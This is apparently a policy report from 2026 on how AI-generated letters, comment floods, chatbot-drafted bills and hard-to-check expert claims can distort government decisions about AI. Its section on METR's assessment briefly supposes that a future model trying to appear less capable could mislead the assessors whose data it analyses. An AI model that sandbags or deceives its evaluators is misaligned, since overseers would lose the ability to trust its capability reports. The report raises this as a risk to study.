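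In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The quick reversal might mean that the order was an overreaction, or that Anthropic had fixed a real problem.

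If the reports about Jassy are right, this is the clearest 2026 case of one source's claim leading to a decision. Without that claim, there would probably have been no order that day. The case fits the targeting view's premise that a sponsor needs only one well-placed official. But Jassy had standing that a stranger with a persuasive letter lacks, because he runs one of the world's largest companies and could speak for its researchers. Amazon's interests were also mixed, because it had invested in Anthropic and developed competing models.

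Amodei's warnings may have made the order more likely. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the episode. Experts who alarm officials do not get to choose how those officials respond. Amodei had asked for testing under clear rules, and he got an order whose reasons the government had not explained in writing.

### Two measures from autumn 2026

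On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The only evidence in Trump's announcement was his claim that "many say" AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet.

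Expert warnings of catastrophe probably had little to do with this announcement. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The announcement also followed a White House meeting with AI executives, after which Trump said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A body to coordinate AI policy would have been useful anyway, after months of disputes between departments. In May, for instance, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) described a clash over Bessent's view that a White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

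In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that it would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

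Expert claims were probably necessary for the bill to be proposed, because hardly anyone would think of banning superintelligence if researchers and company heads had not spent years saying that it was possible and might be close. But those claims have not been enough to pass the bill. They matter much less to the case for Trump's Force, because a president who thinks AI is simply a very valuable industry would also want to coordinate policy on it.

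### Threat inflation and securitisation

Long before language models existed, political scientists studied how governments come to exaggerate dangers. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann's article on the selling of the Iraq War (2004) gives more practical signs of threat inflation, including worst-case claims on several unrelated questions at once and a lower standard of evidence for alarming information than for reassuring information.

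Kaufmann's case shows why citing an expert proves little. In 2002 the Bush administration said Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's own centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. The administration had experts on both sides and publicised the ones who supported its claim.

Kaufmann's signs are useful for AI, but they require a baseline for comparison. If Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, restricting only Anthropic's models was a double standard. Other disputes have no such baseline, because specialists with no stake in the outcome disagree by a factor of ten or more about the gravest risks. An official can then accuse almost anyone of inflating a risk by comparing their claims with those of a less worried expert.

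Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, somebody presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take emergency measures that would otherwise break the rules. Buzan and colleagues mostly regard this as a failure of ordinary politics and would usually prefer to return an issue to normal debate.

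Securitisation theory describes how people treat a danger, not how large the danger is. A government may securitise a real threat, or deal with an imaginary one through ordinary legislation. The theory can therefore explain why an emergency order bypassed normal procedure, but an official cannot use it to decide whether to believe the claim behind the order.

By this standard, the commission's call for a Manhattan Project was an attempt at securitisation that Congress did not fully accept. Sanders made another attempt in December, when he called AI a "national emergency". The order against Fable 5 fits less well because the government took this exceptional measure before it had tried to persuade any audience.

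Claims that national survival is at stake can also lead governments to loosen rules. The administration used the race with China to argue for deregulation in its 2025 plan, and Trump gave the same reason for delaying the May order. A foreign sponsor who exaggerated China's progress in AI could therefore end up reducing American oversight of AI rather than increasing it.

### The missile gap

A famous false estimate in American security policy concerned Soviet intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. American intelligence agencies knew little about how many such missiles the Soviets were building, and based their forecasts mainly on how many the Soviets could build.

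| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 at that time |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that time |
| Now believed for 1961 | 4 |

The forecast of 500 was therefore more than a hundred times too high for 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency in 1960 partly on the claim that America was falling behind. Then photographs from the first spy satellites led to the sharp reduction in the estimate in September 1961. By then the United States had more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union.

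The United States went ahead with the build-up anyway, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of those years, said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, America would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also thought that the American build-up had affected what the Soviet Union decided to build.

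McNamara's statement is unusually direct evidence that a false belief changed a decision, because he helped make that decision. But the estimate was only one cause. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 missiles, contractors and their representatives in Congress wanted the work, and Kennedy would have found it awkward to abandon a campaign promise. These pressures help explain why correcting the number did so little, since supporters of a programme that began with a false claim can go on to defend it on other grounds.

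American officials later made the opposite mistake. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union went on to build, and found that most had been too low. Perhaps analysts had overcorrected after the missile gap. An official embarrassed by an exaggerated AI claim may be tempted to overcorrect too.

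### What happened after the warnings about cyberwar

Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins applied the idea of threat inflation to cybersecurity in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They argued that American officials and consultants were predicting catastrophic attacks on power grids and banks without giving the public evidence to support them. They saw parallels with the months before the Iraq War, including claims based on secret information and news reports that relied on a few official sources. They also complained that the warnings mixed up crime, spying and war, which need different responses. They wanted the government to release more evidence before it spent large sums or imposed new rules.

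Some of the danger has since become real. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. The White House estimated the worldwide damage from the NotPetya worm of 2017 at $10 billion. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it for several days. AI models can now take over simulated company networks without human help, at least when nobody is actively defending those networks. But no cyberattack has yet caused mass deaths or the collapse of a country's banking system.

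Brito and Watkins had a good case on the public evidence of 2011, but a government that relaxed because of their article would have been badly prepared for 2017. They were also right that the kind of threat matters. The 2017 attacks NotPetya and WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, reportedly using a method from a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. Installing updates promptly, which makes sense whatever one believes about cyberwar, would have left many victims much better off.

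### How a false belief misdirects security

A false belief about AI can lead an organisation to spend money on the wrong threat. A hospital that accepted the claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks might buy a product advertised as a defence against AI. It would often do better to spend the money testing whether it can restore its records from backups, which help against ransomware whether or not the attackers used AI.

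Restrictions may also fall on the wrong systems. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical because they can use open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. If so, restricting one company's model mainly inconveniences people who obey the law. When the government cut off Anthropic's models, allied governments also lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Rescorla's argument is weaker where the best closed models are far ahead of the open ones, since a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws.

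Rivals can act on false beliefs as well as true ones. If China's leaders had concluded from the commission's report that the United States was starting a secret crash programme, they might have started their own, and American officials could then have cited the Chinese programme as proof that the commission was right. Rivals do not always escalate, however. In May 2026, while Mythos was in the news, the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about the risks of AI.

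Officials have limited time, so attention to dramatic threats leaves less for ordinary weaknesses. Vance worried about small-town banks, but according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Treasury gave its first private briefing on Mythos to the heads of five systemically important banks. Starting with banks whose failure could bring down others made sense, but large banks also have the most security staff and probably needed the warning least.

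Underestimating a danger also misdirects security measures. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that included a scheme for the government to collect safety test results from AI developers. Sixteen months later, his officials were under pressure and building a voluntary substitute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that several tasks in the new order resemble tasks in Biden's. If the earlier scheme had continued, the government would have had more experience with testing when Mythos appeared.

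Some measures are worth taking under a wide range of beliefs about AI. Much of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, consists of such measures. For example, it tells agencies to hire more cybersecurity specialists and to look for grant money for tools that detect vulnerabilities. These steps would help against human hackers even if every claim about Mythos had been false. A sponsor gains little by misleading an official about AI if the official would choose the same measures anyway.

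### When does underestimation cost more?

How much harm a false belief causes depends on what it leads an official to do. Suppose a security measure costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 100. It pays for itself on average if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent.

If the true chance is 5 percent but a letter convinces the official that it is 15 percent, the official buys the measure and pays 10 to prevent an average loss of 5, which wastes 5. If the true chance is 15 percent but the letter convinces the official that it is 5 percent, the official does nothing, which saves 10 but leads to an average loss of 15, for a net loss of 5. With these numbers, exaggeration is no worse than false reassurance.

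The balance changes with the size of the possible loss. The next table uses larger errors, in which the official mistakes 0.5 percent for 15 percent or the reverse, and the measure still costs 10.

| Possible loss | Chance above which the measure pays | Cost of overestimating (0.5% taken for 15%) | Cost of underestimating (15% taken for 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 140 |

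When the loss is 100, overestimating the danger costs nearly twice as much as underestimating it. The two errors cost the same when the loss is about 129, and underestimating costs 28 times as much when the loss is 1,000. The underreaction view relies on this shift, which occurs because an unnecessary measure can waste no more than its price, while the loss from omitting a necessary one grows with the size of the disaster.

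But the argument assumes that the price is known and that the measure works. Neither was true of the missile gap, because the build-up also influenced what the rival built. Suppose the measure in the table provokes a rival and so raises the chance of a separate loss of 1,000 by 2 percentage points. That adds an expected loss of 20 to the price of 10, for a total of 30. For the larger loss, overestimating now wastes 25 instead of 5, and underestimating loses 120 instead of 140. If the provocation raised the chance by 15 points or more, the measure would do more harm than good even when the official was right about the danger.

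The case for erring on the side of caution is strongest for measures with limited downsides, such as fixing software and testing models before release. It is much weaker for measures that could start an arms race or take useful tools away from defenders. An adviser who receives an alarming letter about AI could recommend the first kind on fairly weak evidence, but should want much better evidence before recommending the second.

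## What happens to democratic oversight

Democratic oversight exists largely so that people outside government can notice bad decisions about AI and press the government to correct them. It needs officials who can learn what citizens want, evidence that outsiders can check, and decisions that opponents can contest. AI-generated text can damage all three without changing any expert's mind, and some of the damage comes from how people react to the text.

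### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and the agency estimated that cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

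The number of emails and some of their contents made the agency's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several others came from one address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

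The Los Angeles Times later used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that called itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company and took credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the emails.

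Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were fake. Even if the five people were a random sample, the share who knew nothing about the emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. People who answer such an inquiry may also differ from those who ignore it.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. GovTech reprinted the Times investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article acknowledges that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers it to clients for personalising messages. He says the company contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules does not believe the denial. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) nevertheless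 presents "at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments" as fact, which overstates the evidence that AI was used.

The more important question for the board was whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them. A clerk who typed thousands of letters under other people's names without their consent would have misled the board just as badly. AI makes it easier to word every letter differently, which removes the identical wording that used to give such campaigns away.

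Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said the same, but a consultant has an obvious reason to advertise success. The board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had warned that he would challenge restrictions on gas appliances in court, and Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about cost. The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes, so even a modest influence could have changed the outcome. But nobody has shown that the emails changed any particular member's vote.

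Takemura describes two other officials, county commissioners in North Carolina, who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and then learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, comments opposing air-quality rules carried the names of ten people who said they had never sent them. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters.

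These campaigns gave officials a possibly false picture of public opinion, whereas the adviser's letter was about what AI can do. A sponsor could use both methods against the same AI bill by sending a few careful letters to advisers and thousands of short ones to legislators.

### How genuine letters lose their value

Most people who use AI to write to officials are probably not trying to deceive anyone. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that about half of the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker there. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026) quotes her as saying, "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught." Her estimate covers one office and can't be taken as a figure for Parliament, especially since a polished human letter and a generated one can look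 alike.

AI is only one reason MPs get more mail. A PoliticsHome article on MPs' workloads reports that the office where Wickens started in the late 2010s might get 1,000 emails a month and that her present one can get double that. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP from another party, has also noticed an increase since 2017. But MPs run their offices separately, and nobody collects the figures. In local government, Newport City Council in Wales described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing", according to Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*.

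The broadest evidence is in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). They searched 12 countries for public services where requests had become more numerous or more complicated and where officials or another credible source blamed AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries. In most, ordinary people were acting in good faith, although a few involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The method cannot show how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the services were getting busier before ChatGPT appeared.

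When officials cannot tell real letters from fake ones, they may start to ignore both. Suppose 300 constituents write about an AI bill, 200 in favour and 100 against, and a sponsor adds 400 fake letters against it. An official who counts every letter sees 500 to 200 against the bill, while one who ignores them all misses that the constituents who wrote supported it two to one. A filter may not help enough. If it catches three quarters of the fakes but also rejects a quarter of the genuine letters on each side, the official is left with 150 letters in favour and 175 against.

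The sponsor in this example gains even if nobody believes the fake letters, because genuine supporters lose their influence. Officials who stop trusting their mail will probably rely more on people they can meet, and lobbyists are much easier to meet than most constituents.

There are signs that this discounting has begun. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities had dismissed consultation responses in batches in a German environmental assessment procedure and a Japanese energy consultation. The MP Chi Onwurah complained in the House of Commons of an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots", as Westminster Brief's *Technology* records. Neither example shows how often officials ignore a real constituent. Researchers could measure that by repeating the 2020 experiment with state legislators and checking whether human-written letters now get fewer replies than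 they did then.

Agencies can sensibly discount repeated arguments to some extent, because a consultation is partly a search for arguments and 10,000 copies of one are no better than a single copy. An agency checking its rule for mistakes can safely ignore the number of letters, but it still has to read enough of them to find the one from an engineer who has spotted a mistake. If it wants to know how many people object, it also needs reliable numbers.

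Governments can also discourage floods by making it harder to write to them. Schmitz and colleagues found that they did this in 14 of the 84 cases, for example by blocking some internet addresses. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than companies. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-generated ones. Journalists exposed the California campaign through freedom of information requests, so a government that restricts such requests to stop machine-written mail may also protect the people who send it.

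### Bills written by chatbots

Legislators receive AI-generated draft bills as well as AI-generated mail. Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) summarises a Politico report of 17 August on the House lawyers who have to repair drafts by Claude and ChatGPT. One recurring problem is that the models confuse ways of providing money, such as tax credits, deductions and grants. The claim that repairing a draft takes longer than starting afresh is the impression of one unnamed person who advises congressional offices.

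In June, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna said that staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result. The leftover words show that the office used a chatbot, but not that the chatbot, or anyone outside the office, influenced the policy.

Covert influence on a bill would probably look like good drafting, unlike drafting mistakes, which help nobody in particular and which an experienced lawyer can often see. The bill in the adviser's example makes companies test their strongest models for hacking ability before release. A draft might define "release" as sale to the general public. That definition is clear and legally sound, but it would have exempted Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations. The House lawyers would have no particular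 reason to object, because their job is to make a bill do what its sponsor wants.

Lobbyists have long given legislators draft text with definitions that favor their side. A staffer who gets a draft from a trade association knows whose interests to look for, but may not think to look for anyone's interests in a draft from a chatbot. A slanted definition in the chatbot's draft could come from an advocacy group's instructions or from the model's training, or the model might have picked the most common definition by chance. Someone would have to compare many drafts and see whether the same party kept benefiting to tell these explanations apart. No one in Raw Story's account alleges covert influence of this kind.

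The two problems could still make each other worse. Lawyers who spend an afternoon correcting "grant" back to "tax credit" have less time to question a definition.

### Evidence that few people can see

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how few people and sources an important public claim can depend on. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment. The table gives METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent rate of progress as a multiple of the earlier rate.

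| Basis for the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark results | 1.9 (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the low last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make them look weaker by comparison. An outsider would need more data to choose between these explanations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

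An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), simplified the finding for the public to development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He cites no survey, but the claim is plausible because hardly anybody else has seen comparable data.

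People who read only a company's public report may also get a different impression than the few who see the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but as METR pointed out, "roughly two" would have been more informative. An official who read only the public version could reasonably have thought the speedup was much smaller.

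When so few people see the evidence, each of them becomes a more valuable target. The 200 letters described earlier would cost about $22,300, including the work of building the system. Suppose five people did METR's work on Anthropic. A sponsor with the same budget could spend almost $4,500 on each of them, enough to keep up a false identity for months. If they were deceived about the redacted data, thousands of readers would accept the mistake without being able to check the data themselves. A rival laboratory or a sceptical student might find the mistake within a week if the data were public.

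A stranger's letter would be a poor way to mislead these assessors, though, because they can compare it with internal data. The company under assessment could mislead them much more easily, because it chooses what to show them and employs the people they interview. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data, so text generated by the company's own products may have helped shape METR's understanding of the company. There is no sign that Anthropic or its models misled METR, and analysts can check a model's calculations. But a future model trying to appear less capable would have a much better opportunity to mislead assessors when analysing their data than when writing letters.

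METR's record offers some reassurance that a small group with private access can still disagree with the company that provides it. METR publicly doubted Anthropic's claim to be below its early warning threshold, and its criticism carried more authority because it had seen the private report. METR (2026) also wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of employees was too small and its questions too crude. That report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outsiders can see that METR disagreed, but often cannot judge which side was right.

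Anthropic has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Withholding information that could speed up other developers protects its business, but people who worry about AI advancing too quickly should also want that information kept private. Publishing the details of an unpatched software flaw would help criminals, and internal records can contain private facts about employees. METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what they cannot check.

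### How an emergency shortens the argument

Securitisation, or treating AI as a threat to survival, can remove the stages at which people would normally contest a decision. An executive order can take effect the same day, while a legislature might take months to hold hearings and amend a bill. Officials may also keep the evidence confidential and consult only the companies that already have it. Skipping these steps speeds up the response but excludes people who might have noticed that the claim of a threat was wrong.

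The sponsor of a persuasion campaign has fewer people to persuade when policy is made by order rather than by legislation. A bill on model testing has to get past a committee, two chambers and a president, and its opponents can call their own witnesses. If the reports about Amazon's chief executive are right, the order that cut off Fable 5's foreign users may have needed only one well-placed source.

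The government relaxed that order within weeks, so opponents can sometimes contest an emergency decision afterwards. But Anthropic is one of the most valuable companies in the world, had officials' attention, and could publish a technical objection that newspapers would cover. A small foreign research group that lost access to the model had the same grievance but hardly any way to press it.

Officials are sometimes right to act before public debate. If a model has found a way into hospital computers, a public hearing on the details would be reckless. The case for haste is weaker when a decision would be equally useful a month later. Trump's October announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, for example, was about coordinating federal policy over years, and nothing in it required excluding Congress.

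### Foreign influence as an accusation

People can also lose the ability to contest a decision if officials treat their objections as foreign propaganda. The debate after OpenAI exposed a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres in June 2026 shows how this might happen.

OpenAI wrote that the operators had tried to manipulate "a legitimate debate", and its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, said there was no evidence that the campaigns had influenced public opinion on a wide scale. But in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to encourage Republicans and AI supporters who were already alleging foreign meddling.

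Some of those allegations came from members of Congress. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a Washington national security research institute, reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate known China-linked propagandists and their efforts to turn Americans against data centres. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, urged the administration to find out whether China-linked entities were fuelling resistance to AI infrastructure. Guthrie's request was broader than Cotton's and could cast suspicion on residents who had never seen a Chinese post.

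FDD quotes OpenAI's phrase about a legitimate debate and notes that politicians of both parties want to limit data centres. But it describes posts about blackouts as "fearmongering" and leaves out OpenAI's statement that it had seen no evidence of a wide effect on public opinion. A reader could easily conclude that China was a major cause of the opposition.

Investigating is reasonable, because the campaign was real and had precedents. In 2022, according to FDD, accounts run from China posed as Texans and opposed plants for processing rare earths, metals that many electronic devices need. But proof that a Chinese company complained about electricity prices does not show that Americans got the complaint from China, or that prices are not rising. Foreign operators look for grievances that are already popular because these are the easiest to spread. Almost any large protest movement will therefore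 eventually attract some foreign support, which its opponents can point to.

Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club made a similar argument in California, saying that CiviClick's role called into question "the validity of the opposition" to the heater rules. Its role does cast doubt on the emails, but some opponents came to the meeting in person because they were genuinely worried about paying for new heaters.

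Experts could face the same accusation, which is one of the concerns behind the underreaction view. No one knows how many people such accusations have silenced, but data centre opponents do not seem to have stopped speaking out, since their cause was a contentious issue in the midterm campaign.

### What citizens gain

The strongest reply to these concerns is that AI lets people without lobbyists make their case as clearly as people who have them. A tenant who has never read a planning document can ask a chatbot to explain one and write a clear objection in an evening. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealing with government. They regard easier access as a public good and warn that some governments have tolerated or deliberately kept complicated procedures because these discourage people from claiming what they are owed.

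This can help people contest decisions. In Germany, claimants now challenge benefit refusals more often because doing so has become easy. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants are more likely to win. But if their chances stay the same, more challenges mean that more people win benefits that an agency had wrongly refused. The extra challenges also make the queue longer, including for people with urgent cases.

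The benefit of AI writing help to citizens is less certain when they compete for a legislator's attention. If every letter is well written, good writing no longer makes any of them stand out. This is fairer to citizens who write badly, because they catch up with those who write well. But a company can still send a lobbyist to the legislator's office, and it can pay for 20,000 letters, which most citizens can't afford.

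California's legislature passed SB 1159 with no votes against it, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. It expressly allows people to use AI for their own participation, provided that they do not write far more often than a person ordinarily would. This is the right distinction, because officials need to know whether a real person holds the opinion. But the ban applies only to AI, so if CiviClick's chief executive is telling the truth, it would not have covered the emails that made the problem famous, even if many of them used people's names without permission.

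AI can also help officials listen to the public. After the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025, a state programme called Engaged California used it to analyse more than a thousand detailed responses from residents, and the city of Fort Collins in Colorado did the same with over 4,000 long comments on a land dispute. Weinberg, whose institute helped develop the Californian approach, argues that this lets governments consider far more comments than their staff could read. It also gives whoever designs the summary a great deal of influence, because a concern that the model leaves out may never reach the official. When Engaged California later asked public employees how to make government more efficient, decision-makers could trace the recommendations back to individual employees' comments, so anyone who doubted the summary could read the originals.

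## What could protect expert and official judgement

Checking a claim protects officials better than checking who or what wrote it. An independent test can expose a false claim whether it came from a language model, a lobbyist or a researcher who made an honest mistake. But testing is slow and expensive, and some claims arrive the day before a vote, so faster and cheaper measures are useful too. The table shows which of the six steps each measure interrupts. The last three columns are judgements based on the evidence below.

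| Measure | Step it interrupts | Stops a false claim in a model's letter? | From a lobbyist? | From an honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what models will write | Before the first | Only if the sponsor uses a restricted model | Rarely | No |
| Threat reports by AI companies | Arrival | If the company notices the campaign | Rarely | No |
| Checks on the sender | Reading and belief | If the sender or sponsor is false | If the lobbyist hides the client | No |
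| Warnings to readers | Belief | Partly | Perhaps | No |
| Independent tests of the claim | Belief and advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate expert estimates | Advice | If it persuaded only a few experts | If it persuaded only a few experts | If only a few experts share it |
| Records of where claims came from | Decision | Once someone exposes it | Once someone exposes it | Once someone finds it |

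### Limits on what models will write

Developers could train models to refuse to manipulate people, or hold back a model that is too good at it. The leading companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a danger to test for before release.

In December 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion among four risks it would track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. At the most serious level of persuasion risk, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. A weaker model that persuaded a tenth of the advisers it wrote to would be useful enough to a sponsor.

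OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher told Fortune that this seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz disagreed. He accepted that society has to do part of the work but did not think this excused OpenAI, and he cited a recommendation from o3, an OpenAI model, to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

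Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the dangers for which it sets a threshold. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which fits a chatbot that advises officials better than it fits a single letter.

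Google's research also suggests that developers can test for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a model with either more or less explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Such tests take longer than an automated benchmark because they need human participants, who are again unlikely to be experts or officials.

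The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Its description of that risk covers attempts to target high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it comes closer to describing the case of the adviser's letter than either company's wording does.

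OpenAI therefore treats the risk differently in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law, does list harmful manipulation, but it defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks and none for this one. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, when the company announced that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest level for hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

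Even strict rules would leave a large gap, because a sponsor can use an open model, such as the small but persuasive Llama model in the UK experiments. Refusals would also take a useful tool away from honest users, because a model usually can't tell whether someone who asks for a convincing letter to a legislator is a worried constituent or an agent for a hidden client.

### Reports on influence operations

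An AI company can see things that no recipient can, such as one customer asking for letters from 50 different invented people. OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts, and OpenAI shared information from the investigation with Meta.

Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence centre that monitors foreign influence, wants AI companies to publish such findings regularly, as social media companies already do. She argues that the reports would give researchers and journalists leads, help other companies act, and build a public record. An official could use that record to look up an unfamiliar institute before citing it.

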